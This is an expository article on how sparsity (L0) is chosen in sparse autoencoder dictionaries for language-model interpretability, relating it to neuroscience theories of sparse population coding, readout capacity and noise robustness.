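# Neural population coding and the choice of sparsity in interpretability dictionaries

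## What does setting the sparsity of a dictionary decide?

Neural population coding is the study of how groups of neurons, rather than single cells, carry information about the world. An old question in the field is how sparse this activity should be, meaning what fraction of the neurons in a group should respond to any one sight, sound or memory. A similar question has come up in research on language models. To read a model's internal activity, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a much simpler network that rewrites each internal state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers have to choose how many entries to use, and the number in published dictionaries ranges from about ten to about five hundred for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model processes at one step.

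### One activation vector

At every layer of a language model, each token has a list of numbers, its activation vector, which later layers use and modify. A common working assumption is that this vector is a sum of directions, one for each concept it represents. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the vector for the token "Canada" might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A concept that the model itself represents in this way is called a feature, and its strength is the length of its direction in the sum.

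Models appear to have far more features than their vectors have dimensions. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a vector with *d* dimensions would have room for only *d* features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active nearly all the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When the features were rarely active, it stored extra ones as well, along directions that were no longer perpendicular. Storing more features than there are dimensions, using overlapping directions, is called superposition.

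Features whose directions overlap distort each other's readings, an effect Elhage and colleagues call interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the example of three colors in two dimensions. If red, green and blue point 120 degrees apart, each color can be read by projecting the vector onto its direction. With red alone at strength 1, red reads 1 while green and blue read −0.5, which a network can clip to zero. With red and green both at strength 1, each reads only 0.5. With all three at strength 1, the directions cancel and every color reads 0. Superposition is therefore useful only when few features are active at once.

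One symptom of it is the neuron that responds to unrelated things. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Nobody can read much from such a neuron by itself, which is why they looked for directions instead. (Directions may not be the whole story either. Some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes, but the standard SAE has one direction per entry.)

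### The sparse autoencoder

Undoing superposition means recovering a long list of feature strengths from a shorter vector. There are more unknowns than equations, so in general the problem has no unique answer. It becomes solvable when most of the unknowns are zero and certain precise mathematical conditions hold.

An SAE attempts this in two steps. The encoder turns the activation vector *x*, with *d* numbers, into a vector *z* with *M* numbers, where *M* is usually much larger than *d*:

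$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Each entry of *z* is a latent. The encoder weights measure how well *x* matches the pattern for that latent, the bias *b* shifts the result, and the activation function σ turns most of the results into zeros. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of the decoder matrix is one latent's direction, and the columns together are the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by the latent's value and adds up the results. Bricken and colleagues built dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used up to 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. A latent is a unit of the SAE, and it may or may not match a feature of the model.

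Training adjusts both matrices so as to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(z)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the SAE fails to rebuild. The second term penalizes activity among the latents, and the coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, the network could reconstruct its input without separating anything, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. The resulting sparsity is usually measured by L0, the average number of latents active on one token. For a given dictionary size and training method, a lower L0 nearly always means a larger reconstruction error.

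### Four ways to set the number

The most direct penalty would be on L0, the number of active latents. But this count changes in jumps, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The first SAEs for language models therefore used the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values, which has a slope and pushes small values to zero. It also reduces large values, so every active latent comes out weaker than it should, an effect known as shrinkage. The network can also lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by scaling all its latents down and its decoder up. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every decoder direction at length one. With this design, researchers can't set L0 directly. They choose λ, the weight on the penalty, and measure L0 after training.

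TopK, which Gao and colleagues brought to language models, removes the sparsity penalty. The encoder keeps the *k* largest latents on each token and zeroes the rest, so L0 equals *k* by construction. The obvious objection is that some tokens carry more information than others, but all get the same *k*.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) addressed this in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by limiting the number of active latents per batch instead of per token. For a batch of *n* tokens, they keep the *n* × *k* largest values, regardless of which tokens they belong to. In one of their dictionaries, some tokens then had a single active latent and others more than 80. Many of the tokens with the fewest were the marker that opens a text, where the model has little to represent yet. Whether a latent is active should not depend on which other tokens are in the batch, so after training they replace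 the competition with one fixed threshold for all latents. Every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this method.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained these thresholds with a penalty on the actual number of active latents. That count has no usable slope, so they estimated one from the values close to a threshold, where a small shift would switch a latent on or off. As with L1, the researcher sets λ and can't set L0 directly, so reaching a particular L0 can take several training runs. In *Gemma Scope 2*, a release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) changed the penalty to grow with the squared distance between L0 and a target, using targets of 10, 50, 100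 and 150.

### How a real feature drops out

Suppose the vector for "Canada" contains just two features, "country" at strength 3 and "starts with C" at strength 0.5. Suppose also that their directions are at right angles and that the dictionary already has a correct latent for each. The only remaining question is how active each latent should be.

Under an L1 penalty, the loss is smallest when each latent equals its feature's strength minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. Under a penalty on the number of active latents, keeping a latent active adds λ to the loss but reduces the error by the square of its feature's strength, so it is worth keeping only if that square exceeds λ.

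| Rule | Setting | "country" | "starts with C" | Active latents | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | λ = 0.2 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.02 |
| L1 penalty | λ = 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Count penalty (JumpReLU) | λ = 0.2 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Count penalty (JumpReLU) | λ = 0.3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| TopK | *k* = 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| TopK | *k* = 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

In every design, a tighter setting turns off "starts with C", even though the model represents it. L1 also weakens the remaining feature. BatchTopK can drop the weaker feature even at *k* = 2. If the batch contains a second token with features at strengths 2, 1.5 and 1, the four largest values are 3 from "Canada" and all three from the second token, so "Canada" gets only one latent. These are best cases because they solve for each token separately, whereas a real encoder uses the same weights for all tokens.

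The damage adds little to the loss. Under TopK with *k* = 1, the squared error is 0.25, which is under 3 percent of the whole vector's squared length of 9.25. Squared error weights a feature by its size in the vector, regardless of its effect later in the model. Gao and colleagues make the general point that an SAE with some error left may miss the features that matter most for behavior.

Keeping every value above zero would let in false readings, because many of the small values are false. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that when a feature is absent, the encoder's reading for it is low but not reliably negative. Superposition alone would produce this. If five feature directions are spread evenly around a circle, neighbors are 72 degrees apart, so one feature at strength 1 produces a reading of 0.31 on each of its neighbors. A threshold of 0.4 removes those false readings, but it also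 removes a feature that is present by itself at strength 0.3. A better encoder can reduce the confusion, but where real and false readings overlap in size, any threshold will keep some false readings and remove some real ones.

### The vocabulary of neuroscience

Neuroscientists encountered the same trade-off earlier and described it in different terms. A population code represents a stimulus by the joint activity of many neurons, and its coding level, *f*, is the average fraction of them that one stimulus activates. A code with a low *f* is sparse. For a dictionary, *f* is L0 divided by the number of latents, so it can change while L0 stays fixed. McDougall and colleagues offer dictionaries with an L0 of 50 at two sizes, and the coding level is 0.3 percent with about 16,000 latents but 0.005 percent with about a million. Widening a dictionary at a fixed L0 makes the code sparser in the neuroscientist's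 sense, so a theory about *f* does not translate directly into advice about L0.

Sparseness has two meanings even within neuroscience. It can refer to how few neurons respond to a given stimulus, or to how few stimuli a given neuron responds to. Suppose there are ten neurons and ten stimuli. If each neuron responds to a different stimulus, every stimulus activates a tenth of the population. The same is true if one neuron responds to every stimulus and the other nine are silent, but then the code is useless for telling the stimuli apart.

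Setting L0 controls the average number of latents active per token, but not how often each latent fires. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents could go permanently silent during training without countermeasures, which reduced the figure to 7 percent in their largest SAE. At the other extreme, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found latents that fired on more than a tenth of all tokens and tended to be harder to interpret. These made up under 0.06 percent of a dictionary of 131,000, but eighty such latents would account for eight or more of the active latents on the average token, a large share of an L0 of 50. McDougall and colleagues add a separate penalty to discourage latents from firing this often.

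Measuring sparseness in a brain is harder than counting latents, because neurons are rarely at exactly zero. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness of the Neuronal Representation of Stimuli*, showed macaque monkeys 68 images, 23 of faces and 45 of natural scenes, and recorded from neurons in the temporal visual cortex that they had selected for responding to faces. For a neuron with firing rate *rᵢ* to image *i* out of *n*, they computed

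$$a = \frac{\left(\sum_i r_i/n\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2/n}$$

If a neuron either fires at one fixed rate or stays silent, *a* is the fraction of images that make it fire. The average over their neurons was 0.65, a rather distributed code. When they subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing rate (its rate with no image on the screen) before computing *a*, the average fell to 0.33. Two reasonable definitions of "active" therefore give sparsity values that differ by a factor of two, so a brain's coding level should be compared only loosely with a dictionary's.

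There is no single level of sparsity in the brain for a dictionary to copy. The review *Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits* (Panzeri, Janotte and colleagues, 2022) describes sparse codes in the sensory areas of the cortex and denser ones in higher areas. Sparsity also differs between the layers of a single area. The reasons are not fully clear, but one theory discussed in the review is that sparse codes suit encoding large amounts of information, while denser ones suit sending results over long distances with fewer connections.

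How good a code is also depends on how it is read. The standard method in this theory is a linear readout, which multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight, adds up the products and, for a yes-or-no answer, compares the sum with a threshold. This is a crude model of what one downstream neuron could do. In work on language models, a linear readout trained on activations or latents is called a linear probe.

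### From natural images to language models

The SAE descends from an attempt to explain the visual cortex. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field proposed that natural images have sparse structure, meaning that a few elements from a large set are enough to describe any one image. They wrote each image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions (small image templates) and minimized the reconstruction error plus λ times a cost for spreading activity over many weights. They had to choose λ, as people who train SAEs with a sparsity penalty do. One of the costs they tried was the absolute value of each weight, which is the L1 penalty.

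Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. Most of the functions became small, oriented, edge-like templates, each tuned to a particular scale. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex have the same main spatial properties, although the training used no information about neurons. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch and mostly don't resemble the receptive fields of known cortical cells. A follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), studied the overcomplete case, where the code has more elements than the input has effective dimensions, which is also the problem superposition poses.

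Bricken's doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), describes the SAE as building directly on Olshausen and Field's work. The main change is that an SAE's encoder estimates the weights in a single pass, whereas Olshausen and Field solved a small optimization problem for every image. This takes less compute, and Bricken and colleagues had billions of activations to process in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

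The purpose of the sparse code also changed. Olshausen and Field offered theirs as a hypothesis about what the visual cortex does. An SAE's code is a description that researchers impose on a model, which makes it easy to confuse three different things that are all called "sparse".

Brain activity is sparse to some degree, and experimenters can measure how sparse it is. If the theory of superposition is right, the features active in a language model are also sparse, but nobody knows how many are active at once. Researchers can count them in a toy model because they specify the features themselves, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the mean number active at once as its measure of sparsity. For a real model, researchers can set only L0, the number of latents an SAE allows to be active at once. Lowering L0 reduces how many features the SAE's description can include, without changing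 how many the model uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a choice of L0 can therefore be wrong, and is not merely a matter of taste.

### What the choice is for

Researchers want three things from a dictionary, and L0 affects all of them. First, they want latents that people can interpret. Bricken and colleagues ask that a person be able to describe which inputs activate a latent, and that its effects on later layers fit that description. The amount people have to read also matters. At an L0 of 50, a thousand-token conversation produces 50,000 latent activations at a single layer.

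The second is faithfulness to the model. The usual test is to replace the original activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with their 16-million-latent SAE, the predictions were about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. On an older scale, where zero means deleting the activation, the same SAE scores 98.2 percent. That scale overstates faithfulness, because deleting the activation does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well.

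The third is human oversight. Bricken and colleagues hoped that a good dictionary would let people watch for a particular feature, such as one relevant to safety, and predictably change a model's behavior by changing that feature's value. Monitoring requires a latent that fires whenever the concept is present, even weakly, so the silenced feature in the "Canada" example matters more here than it would for someone browsing the dictionary to get a general picture.

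A low loss does not guarantee any of the three. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having an entry for each, but would be uninteresting. The three also need not be best at the same L0. In the same experiments, allowing more active latents made it harder to explain latents by simple patterns of tokens, but up to a point it made them better at picking out known concepts.

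## How many patterns can a linear readout learn from a sparse code?

One basic measure of a linear readout is its capacity: the largest number of activity patterns for which it can learn arbitrary yes-or-no answers. The usual theory assigns the answers at random, so no rule connects them to the patterns and the readout has to memorize. Real tasks have more structure than that, but random answers give a baseline that can be worked out exactly. (Capacity in this sense is about what a reader can learn. How many features a model can store is a separate question.)

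### Two patterns per weight

Each pattern can be treated as a point in a space with *N* dimensions, one for each input unit. A linear readout divides this space with a flat boundary and outputs "yes" for points on one side and "no" for points on the other. *p* points can be labeled "yes" or "no" in 2^*p* ways, and Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of these labelings a flat boundary through the origin can produce.

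The argument adds one point at a time. Take an assignment that some boundary already produces for *p* points, and add a new point. If one of the boundaries that work passes exactly through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so the old assignment leads to two new ones. Otherwise it leads to only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one of its *N* degrees of freedom, so the number of assignments that double is the count for *N* − 1 dimensions:

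$$C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1)$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, applies this rule repeatedly to reach the full count:

$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

With two inputs, a readout can produce 6 of the 8 possible assignments for three patterns and 8 of the 16 for four. For *p* patterns and *N* inputs, the fraction it can produce equals the chance of getting fewer than *N* heads in *p* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This fraction is exactly one half at *p* = 2*N*, and for large *N* it drops sharply around that point. A readout with 1,000 inputs can learn about 99 percent of random assignments for 1,900 patterns, but under 2 percent for 2,100. Capacity is therefore about 2*N*, or two patterns per weight.

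Cover also showed that, because of this flexibility, a readout needs a large training set to determine how it classifies a new pattern. In large networks with 2*N* training patterns or fewer, nearly every new pattern could still fall on either side, depending on which of the fitting boundaries the readout uses. A linear probe's perfect fit to fewer than 2*N* training examples therefore reveals very little without a test on new examples.

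### Sparse inputs and sparse answers

Cover's count holds regardless of how many inputs are active, as long as the points are in general position, meaning that no *N* of them are linearly dependent. A code can be too sparse to meet this condition, for example if it has so few possible patterns that they repeat. When the condition is met, making the inputs sparser does not let an optimally trained readout learn more.

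A linear readout can learn more patterns when one of its two answers is rare. Berg and Engel (1998), in *A multifractal phase-space analysis of perceptrons with biased patterns*, separated this effect from that of input sparsity for a readout with binary inputs. Capacity rose as the balance between "yes" and "no" answers became more uneven, but the fraction of active inputs had no influence on it, whether or not the answers were balanced.

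The effects of sparse inputs and sparse answers are easy to confuse because much of the classic theory concerns attractor networks, in which every neuron receives input from all the others and a memory is a pattern of activity that sustains itself. Each neuron is then a linear readout of the rest, and its correct answer is its own state in the pattern. If the patterns are sparse, both the inputs and the answers are sparse. Gardner (1987) found that the maximum capacity of such a network rises as its patterns become more unbalanced. People can easily mistake this for a benefit of sparse inputs.

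Let *f* be the fraction of patterns to which a readout should answer "yes". Across a large group of readouts, this is the group's coding level. For small *f*, the best possible capacity is

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{N}{2f\,|\ln f|}$$

as Feng and Brunel (2021) report in *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories*. The result comes from a 1988 paper by Elizabeth Gardner, who used methods from statistical physics. Shcherbina and Tirozzi (2001), in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem*, later gave a rigorous proof of the underlying theory for random patterns.

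A more general formula, which *A theory of learning with constrained weight-distribution* (2022) reproduces, holds for any *f* and shows where the gain comes from. For a readout with unconstrained weights and an adjustable threshold θ, it reduces to

$$\frac{N}{p_{\max}} = \min_\theta\left[\,f\int_{-\theta}^{\infty}(t+\theta)^2\,Dt + (1-f)\int_{\theta}^{\infty}(t-\theta)^2\,Dt\,\right]$$

where *Dt* weights each value of *t* by the standard bell curve. Before any learning, the readout's weighted sums for random patterns follow a bell curve too. A pattern on the wrong side of the threshold needs a correction, and its cost is the square of its distance from the threshold. The first integral is the average cost of a "yes" pattern and the second that of a "no" pattern. When *f* is one half, the best threshold is in the middle, the average cost is one half, and the formula gives Cover's 2*N*.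 When *f* is 0.01, the best threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the middle. About 96 percent of the "no" patterns are then on the correct side from the start, and most of the cost comes from the few "yes" patterns. The fraction of active inputs doesn't appear, because any effect it has can be absorbed into the threshold.

A probe on a dictionary takes the latents as inputs and predicts whether some concept is present. Researchers choose L0, which affects the inputs, but how rare the concept is depends on the text.

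### What a stored pattern is worth

An answer that is "no" 99 times in 100 is easy to guess, so storing it takes little information. The information in one answer, in bits, is

$$H(f) = -f\log_2 f-(1-f)\log_2(1-f)$$

Feng and Brunel cite an estimate of about 1 percent for the coding level in the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory. For a readout with 1,000 inputs, this level compares with a balanced code as follows, using the formula that holds for any *f*:

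| | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns it can learn | 2,000 | about 19,000 |
| Patterns with the answer "yes" | 1,000 | about 190 |
| Information per answer | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Total information | 2,000 bits | about 1,550 bits |

The sparse case has more than nine times as many patterns, but less information in total and fewer than a fifth as many "yes" answers. (The formula for small *f* would give only about 11,000 patterns here, because it becomes accurate very slowly as *f* falls.) The information per weight falls from 2 bits for a balanced code to 0.72 bits in the limit of extreme sparsity. So for an ideal learner, sparse answers divide slightly less information among many more patterns.

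For a simple learner the balance is different. In 1988 Mikhail Tsodyks and Mikhail Feigelman analyzed an attractor network with a Hebbian rule, one in which each weight depends only on the activity of the two neurons it connects. For each stored pattern, the rule adds to the weight between two neurons the product of their deviations from average activity:

$$W_{ij} \propto \sum_{\mu}(\eta_i^\mu-f)(\eta_j^\mu-f)$$

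Here η is 1 if the neuron is active in pattern μ and 0 if it is silent. At *f* = 0.5 this rule stores only about 0.14*N* patterns, 7 percent of the best possible number. Feng and Brunel find that it reaches about a third of the best possible number at *f* = 0.01, and matches it in the limit as *f* approaches zero. The information held per weight under this rule therefore rises as *f* falls. They also show that limiting weights to two values lowers capacity by a factor of only about 1.6 in the sparse limit. Since a neuron has no obvious way of finding the optimal weights, a good part of the case for sparse memories in the brain is that a simple rule can learn them well.

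### Maps onto a sparse layer

Brains often turn a dense code into a sparse one. In the fly, an odor activates 59 percent of the projection neurons that carry signals out of the first smell center but only 6 percent of the Kenyon cells that receive them, according to figures collected in Baldi and Vershynin's *A Theory of Capacity and Sparse Neural Encoding* (2021). An SAE's encoder similarly turns a dense activation vector into sparse latents.

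Baldi and Vershynin ask how many input-target pairs such a map can store when each target unit is a separate linear readout with a threshold. For random inputs, and with *p* much larger than *N*, they prove that the map can store all the pairs up to a sharp limit and fails beyond it. The limit is where

$$2pf\ln(p/N) = N$$

At *f* = 0.01 this gives about 17.5*N*, close to the 19*N* from Gardner's approach, though the method is entirely different.

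The second half of their proof is geometric. Each random input has a length of about √*N*, and about *pf* inputs have the answer "yes". Because these inputs point in random directions, they largely cancel when averaged, so their average has a length of only about √(*N*/*pf*). The "no" inputs surround the origin, and the solid shape with them as its corners contains a ball of radius about √(2 ln(*p*/*N*)). Once the average of the "yes" inputs is inside that ball, no flat boundary can separate the two groups, because any boundary with all the "yes" inputs on one side also has their average on that side. Setting the two lengths equal gives the limit. Sparser targets help because fewer "yes" inputs cancel less, so their average stays farther from the origin.

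The number of target units hardly affects capacity, since each unit learns separately. A simple Hebbian rule also works, but with lower capacity. Baldi and Vershynin find that making the inputs sparse as well has almost no effect on the number of pairs that can be learned, provided that the number of active inputs stays well above the logarithm of the product of the number of pairs and the number of target units.

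### Local, sparse and dense codes

Baldi and Vershynin call their result somewhat paradoxical because there are fewer sparse patterns than dense ones. The difference is large even in a population of 20 units. The table compares codes with one active unit per pattern (local), three (sparse) and ten (dense).

| Code | Active units | Available patterns | Average units shared by two different patterns |
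|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Sparse | 3 | 1,140 | 0.45 |
| Dense | 10 | 184,756 | 5 |

The paradox goes away because the readout is limited by its number of weights when the code has patterns to spare. With 20 weights, it can learn arbitrary answers for about 40 patterns, and the sparse and dense codes both have far more patterns than that. The local code has only 20. The readout can learn any answers for those 20 because each pattern has its own weight, but this makes it a lookup table, so learning the answer for one pattern doesn't help with another. *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks* (Rolls and Treves, 1990) gives this as the reason not to use only one neuron per item. A code that uses several neurons per item can generalize, complete a partial input and still work after losing some neurons.

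The sparse code has a real advantage over the dense one because its patterns overlap less. Two dense patterns share half of their active units on average, while two sparse ones share 15 percent. In larger populations, chance overlaps big enough to cause a mistake become extremely rare. *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?* (Ahmad and Hawkins, 2016) considers 10,000 neurons, of which 300 are active at a time. Each detector is a short stretch of a neuron's input branch that connects to only 30 of the active neurons in its pattern and responds when at least 15 of those fire. With a million such detectors for a million random patterns, the chance that a new random pattern sets off any of them is about one in a billion. The only training involved is connecting each detector to some of the active neurons in its pattern.

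### When sparse inputs do help

Low overlap matters most when the learning rule is too simple to correct for overlap. In the simplest Hebbian rule, a weight grows whenever its input and output are active together, and it never shrinks. When the network recalls one pattern, every other stored pattern that shares active inputs with it adds to the output. Firing rates can't be negative, so these contributions add up instead of canceling. Rolls and Treves estimate that the number of patterns such a network can tell apart, if its outputs have a threshold, grows as 1/*a*², where *a* is the fraction of active inputs.

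In 1969, David Willshaw and colleagues proposed a memory in which each connection is either off or on, and switches on permanently the first time its input and output are active together. If a fraction *a* of the units is active on each side, one stored pair switches on a fraction *a*² of the connections. After 1/*a*² pairs, about 63 percent of all connections are on, and stored pairs become hard to tell from new ones. In a large enough network, this happens after 4 pairs when *a* = 0.5 and after 10,000 when *a* = 0.01.

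Most of this advantage depends on the crude rule. If the rule instead subtracts each input's average activity, a weight shrinks when the output is active and the input is quieter than usual. Rolls and Treves find that sparse inputs then no longer increase capacity in a network of purely linear neurons. With a threshold at the output, their formula for binary patterns still gives some benefit, but going from half the inputs active to almost none can at most double the capacity. By contrast, capacity keeps growing roughly as 1/*f* as the outputs become sparser.

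Pentti Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory gets low overlap by adding a large layer of neurons, each with a fixed address. As Bricken's thesis describes it, the memory writes each pattern into every neuron whose address is within a set distance of the pattern's own address, so a single neuron holds a mixture of patterns. To read, the memory sums the contents of all the neurons near a query. The number of neurons that a query shares with a stored pattern falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them, so the closest pattern usually dominates the sum.

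A probe on a dictionary is trained by optimization, so it is more like Cover's readout than Willshaw's memory. The argument that sparse codes are better because they overlap less is therefore weaker for probes than for brains, though it could still matter for a detector built by simply adding up a few latents.

### Clouds instead of points

These counts all assume that each pattern is a single point with its own random answer. In real tasks the answers are related to the patterns, which can raise or lower capacity. *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* shows that capacity can fall below 2*N* when similar patterns need different answers. It was about 1.82*N* in one case, where the patterns and answers came from a random sequence of bits.

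In recognition, by contrast, many different patterns need the same answer. A face seen from every angle produces a cloud of responses, which neuroscientists call a manifold. A readout for that face has to put the entire cloud on one side of its boundary. In 2018 SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Haim Sompolinsky calculated the capacity for this problem, which is the number of clouds with random answers that a linear readout can separate.

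Cover's result gives the two extremes. If the clouds are tiny, they behave like points and the capacity is 2*N*. Now suppose that each of *P* clouds extends very far in *D* directions. The readout has to ignore all of those directions, since otherwise some part of a cloud would cross the boundary. That uses up *DP* of its *N* dimensions, and in the remaining *N* − *DP* each cloud shrinks to a point. Cover's count then gives *P* = 2(*N* − *DP*), or

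$$P = \frac{2N}{1+2D}$$

A readout with 1,000 inputs can separate 2,000 single points, but only about 95 clouds that each extend in ten directions. Between these extremes, capacity depends on the clouds' effective size and effective dimension. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky calculate both from the points on each cloud that determine where the boundary can go, so the rest of the cloud matters much less.

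This is closer to a monitor's task, since a monitor should respond to every sentence that expresses a concept, not only to those in its training set. Input sparsity can also matter here in a way that Cover's count leaves out. Changing the coding level can change the size and dimension of the clouds and the distance between them. Noise also enlarges the clouds, so the sparsest code is not necessarily the easiest to read.

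## Does a sparser code make recognition more robust to noise?

A code for recognition should produce clearly different activity for similar inputs that need different answers (discrimination) and nearly the same activity for noisy versions of a single input (generalization). In the standard models, a sparser code improves discrimination but also amplifies noise, so the best coding level is usually low but not as low as possible.

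### How a random layer separates inputs

Most of this theory concerns expansion layers, large populations of neurons that re-encode the activity of smaller ones. The granule cells of the cerebellum and the fly's Kenyon cells are two examples. David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed that granule cells perform pattern separation, turning similar inputs into less similar patterns so that a downstream neuron can learn different responses to them.

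In the simplest model, each expansion neuron computes a randomly weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the coding level. *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (2020) studies a close variant in which only the *k* neurons with the largest sums stay active. A TopK encoder does the same with trained weights instead of random ones.

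Suppose there are 100 input units, each at +1 or −1, and two inputs differ in 25 of them. A neuron's sums for the two inputs will be similar but not equal. If the threshold falls between the sums, the neuron fires for only one of the inputs. With a high threshold, this happens to most of the active neurons, because large sums are rare and most that exceed the threshold do so narrowly. At a coding level of 0.5, 67 percent of the neurons that fire for the first input also fire for the second, compared with 13 percent at a coding level of 0.01.

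Unfortunately, the same arithmetic applies to noise. Suppose noise flips 10 of the 100 units and a neuron's sums have a standard deviation of 1. The neuron's new sum is then 0.8 times the old one plus a random part with a standard deviation of 0.6. At a coding level of 0.5, the threshold is zero and the sums of active neurons exceed it by 0.8 on average, so about 80 percent of those neurons stay active. At a coding level of 0.01, the threshold is 2.33 and the sums of active neurons exceed it by only 0.34 on average, so only 38 percent stay active.

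The table compares the two effects. Distance is the fraction of units that differ between two patterns, divided by the fraction that would differ between unrelated patterns, so 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated.

| Layer | Distance to a noisy copy (10 units flipped) | Distance to a different input (25 units differ) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Expansion, *f* = 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
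| Expansion, *f* = 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Expansion, *f* = 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.88 |

Expansion increases the distances between all patterns, but the distance from the original to its noisy copy grows proportionally more than the distance to a different stimulus. At the input, the different stimulus is 2.5 times as far away as the noisy copy, but after the sparsest expansion it is only 1.4 times as far. Very small differences grow the most proportionally. If noise flips one unit in 200, a distance of 0.01 becomes 0.09 at *f* = 0.5 and 0.15 at *f* = 0.01.

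*Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations* (Babadi and Sompolinsky, 2014) derives this amplification mathematically and shows that it increases with sparseness. In a lecture on the work, Sompolinsky gives an example where noise grows from 0.2 to 0.6 after one random layer. Mao and Ryali's class slides, *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Systems*, give the intuition that when few units are active, the ones that switch on or off are a larger share of the active units.

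### The dimension of a code

If random expansion increases the distance between noisy copies of an input relative to the distance between different inputs, it needs some other advantage to be worthwhile. That advantage is higher dimension, which means the population's responses are effectively spread over more independent directions. A linear readout can use a new neuron only if its activity isn't a weighted sum of the other neurons' activity.

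To calculate dimension, take the covariance matrix of the neurons' activity across inputs. Its eigenvalues λ*ᵢ* are the variances along perpendicular directions, and the dimension is

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Three directions with equal variance give *D* = 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give only about 1.5, because nearly all the activity lies along one line. *Dimensionality in recurrent spiking networks* calls this measure the participation ratio and notes that it depends only on the covariances between pairs of neurons. If all *M* neurons have the same variance, it becomes

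$$D = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\langle\rho^2\rangle}$$

where ⟨ρ²⟩ is the average squared correlation between two neurons. Even weak correlations matter in a large population. With 1,000 neurons and correlations of about 0.1, the dimension is only about 91.

A high threshold raises the dimension by weakening these correlations. If the summed inputs to two expansion neurons have a correlation of 0.1, their activity will have a correlation of about 0.06 at *f* = 0.5, but only 0.01 at *f* = 0.01. For 100 random inputs and 1,000 expansion neurons, the dimension is about 200 at *f* = 0.5, 455 at *f* = 0.1 and 930 at *f* = 0.01. Without a threshold, the dimension could not exceed 100, because the layer would only rotate and stretch the input.

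Adding neurons has diminishing returns because they all draw on the same inputs. At *f* = 0.1, a layer of 10,000 neurons has a dimension of about 770, and the dimension never gets much past 830, however large the layer. Sompolinsky points out that this limit is visible when 100 inputs feed 1,000 neurons. The activity spreads over all 1,000 directions, but the 100 strongest have more variance than they would in a truly random code.

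High dimension isn't always good, partly because *D* doesn't distinguish useful variation from noise. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* summarizes the usual view that high dimension helps a network classify signals, while compression into fewer dimensions helps it generalize to new ones.

### How many connections each neuron needs

Dimension also depends on how many inputs each expansion neuron receives. Granule cells receive only about four and Kenyon cells about seven, far fewer than neurons in the cerebral cortex, which led Ashok Litwin-Kumar and colleagues to ask in 2017 how many an expansion neuron should receive.

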